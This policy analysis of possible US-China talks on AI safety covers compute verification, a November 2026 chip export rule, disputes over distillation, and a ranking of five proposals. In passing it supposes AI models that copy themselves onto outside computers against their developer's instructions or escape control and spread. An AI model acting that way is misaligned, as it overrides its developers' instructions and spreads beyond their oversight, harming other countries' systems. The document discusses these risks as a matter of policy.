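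Governments can see large data centres from space and track chip sales and electricity use, but they have more difficulty finding out what the chips are being used for. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying computing power are at an early stage and would have to resist tampering. A developer could also split its work between several sites or find a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

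Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the evaluators Amodei proposes would have the same access as employees while a model was in training. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but current rules do not provide for independent evaluators to be based inside a laboratory. China's binding rules also apply only when a company offers an AI service to the public, so they might not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

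With present verification, a country that slowed down honestly could lose to one that cheated, which is a good reason not to accept a strict cap. The two governments could still agree in advance on what would justify a temporary joint stop, such as a model copying itself onto outside computers against its developer's instructions. Neither would have to slow down until such an event happened, and both would have time to work out how to verify that the other had stopped.

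### Chips, copying and the dispute over slowing down

None of the five proposals requires the United States to sell chips to China, but chips affect whether Beijing wants to talk at all. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a new rule on advanced chips (the law firm WilmerHale dates it to 15 November). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

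Earlier rules restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but they could still rent computing power in other countries. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

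WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced the rule as written and directed by the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent leads the talks on AI safety while his own department helps to tighten the controls that Beijing most wants to remove. He can credibly offer changes to the rule, which makes it harder to keep AI safety separate from chip controls in the talks. The rule is also interim, and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the last day for comments.

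Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press in September that if Washington wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power, Chinese officials will ask what that cooperation looks like. The proposals on testing and on autonomous craft partly answer that question, since both could help China even with fewer chips.

The two governments also disagree about distillation, in which a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In the week before 14 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to use distillation to extract the abilities of American models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, said many AI companies use distillation,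 and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, the Los Angeles Times reports.

This dispute affects the exchange of test methods. Testing a model and copying it both involve sending it many questions and recording the answers, so an American company would have trouble telling a Chinese safety test from an attempt to copy its model. The two countries could exchange written methods more easily than access to models, at least at first.

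Beijing rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown two days after he made it. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". But Amodei had also called for continued limits on chip sales to China. The reaction shows that Beijing dislikes this combination, but does not show how it would respond to equal limits without tighter chip controls.

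Trump has also resisted limits. On 13 September he played down calls for government action to slow AI, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". After the Shenzhen meeting he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He now seems open to modest safety rules, but a strict limit on development would still not meet his condition, since much of the value of AI companies rests on the expectation that their models will keep improving.

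### Do talks mainly help Beijing?

The best argument against talks is that China can benefit from them without making an agreement. Chinese companies are trying to build their own advanced chips, and Bessent thinks they are "probably many years behind", The Straits Times reported. Every month Washington postpones a new export control to preserve good relations gives them more time to catch up. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing needs to stop the "spiral" of export controls and should negotiate "night and day" with friendly members of Trump's team.

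China may also feel pressure to get concessions soon. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to push for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January 2027. On this view, safety talks are a way for China to keep Trump friendly until then. At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials quickly turned from runaway AI to export controls, which supports the suspicion that China uses safety talks to seek concessions.

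An agreement could also be unequal, because the United States would be more likely than China to keep a promise that nobody could verify. American journalists, courts and members of Congress could expose a secret American programme, but China has few independent institutions that could do the same.

These are serious arguments against any deal that exchanges chips for promises, but they are weaker against talks as such. Washington released its chip rule three days before a friendly summit, so the dialogue did not prevent new controls. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told NDTV that summits would not change the American choice to compete with China. Nobody has shown that the talks delayed the rule, although sceptics can argue that Washington might have acted sooner without them, since The National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited".

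Rivals have the most to gain from talking because they are the most likely to misread each other. If a British AI agent damaged an American hospital's computers, officials in Washington would call London and probably believe the explanation. They would have much more reason to suspect an attack if the agent came from China. The United States also has few other ways to exchange technical information with China, though it has many with its allies.

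A country can be harmed by its rival's accidents. The United States shared its early nuclear safety designs with the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. A Chinese model that escaped its developer's control could likewise spread to American computers, and winning the AI race would not undo the damage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would keep happening until a catastrophe forced everyone to reconsider. Talks could help governments learn about these dangers with less harm.

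The case for talks is stronger if the United States refuses to loosen chip export controls in exchange for them. It could offer rules that help both sides and walk away if China asked for more. China might then refuse, as it largely did in Geneva, but the United States would lose little except officials' time. The main danger is that a president who wants a successful summit will give up a useful export control in return for a vague statement.

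### Which proposals to try first

The table ranks the proposals from 1 (best) to 5. Feasibility means the chance that the two governments could agree on a useful version within about two years. The ranking for risk assumes that they agree on such a version and carry it out.

| Proposal | Feasibility | Risk removed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | 1 | 5 | Bessent already expects it, but a company can test a model and release it anyway |
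| Incidents agreement for autonomous craft | 2 | 4 | Officers already meet every year, but rules prevent accidents and not deliberate confrontations |
| Action against non-state groups | 3 | 3 | Both sides want it, but they distrust each other's police and cannot recall open models |
| Checks on the nuclear promise | 4 | 2 | A mistake could kill millions, but China guards its nuclear secrets closely |
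| Limits on the pace of development | 5 | 1 | A limit could reduce many dangers at once, but neither side accepts the cost or can verify it |

The ranking by feasibility is more certain than the ranking by risk, which depends on how likely one thinks each disaster is. Someone who considers an AI-assisted epidemic more likely than a false nuclear alarm would rank action against non-state groups above checks on the nuclear promise. Someone who thinks frontier models will soon stop improving would rank limits on their development much lower.

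The easiest proposals remove the least risk because they require the least of each government. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who suggests the two sides may want to start with something easy and build trust. He was comparing farm trade with AI and chips, but his reasoning also applies within AI. But easy steps do not automatically build trust, and the two governments could exchange test methods for years without discussing anything harder.

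The incidents agreement is the best choice for an early formal deal because each side could see violations for itself, and neither would need to reveal how its models work or change its chip policy. Officials should start exchanging test methods at the same time, even though this would remove little risk on its own. They would need common tests to decide which models to keep from criminals and which abilities should lead both countries to stop.
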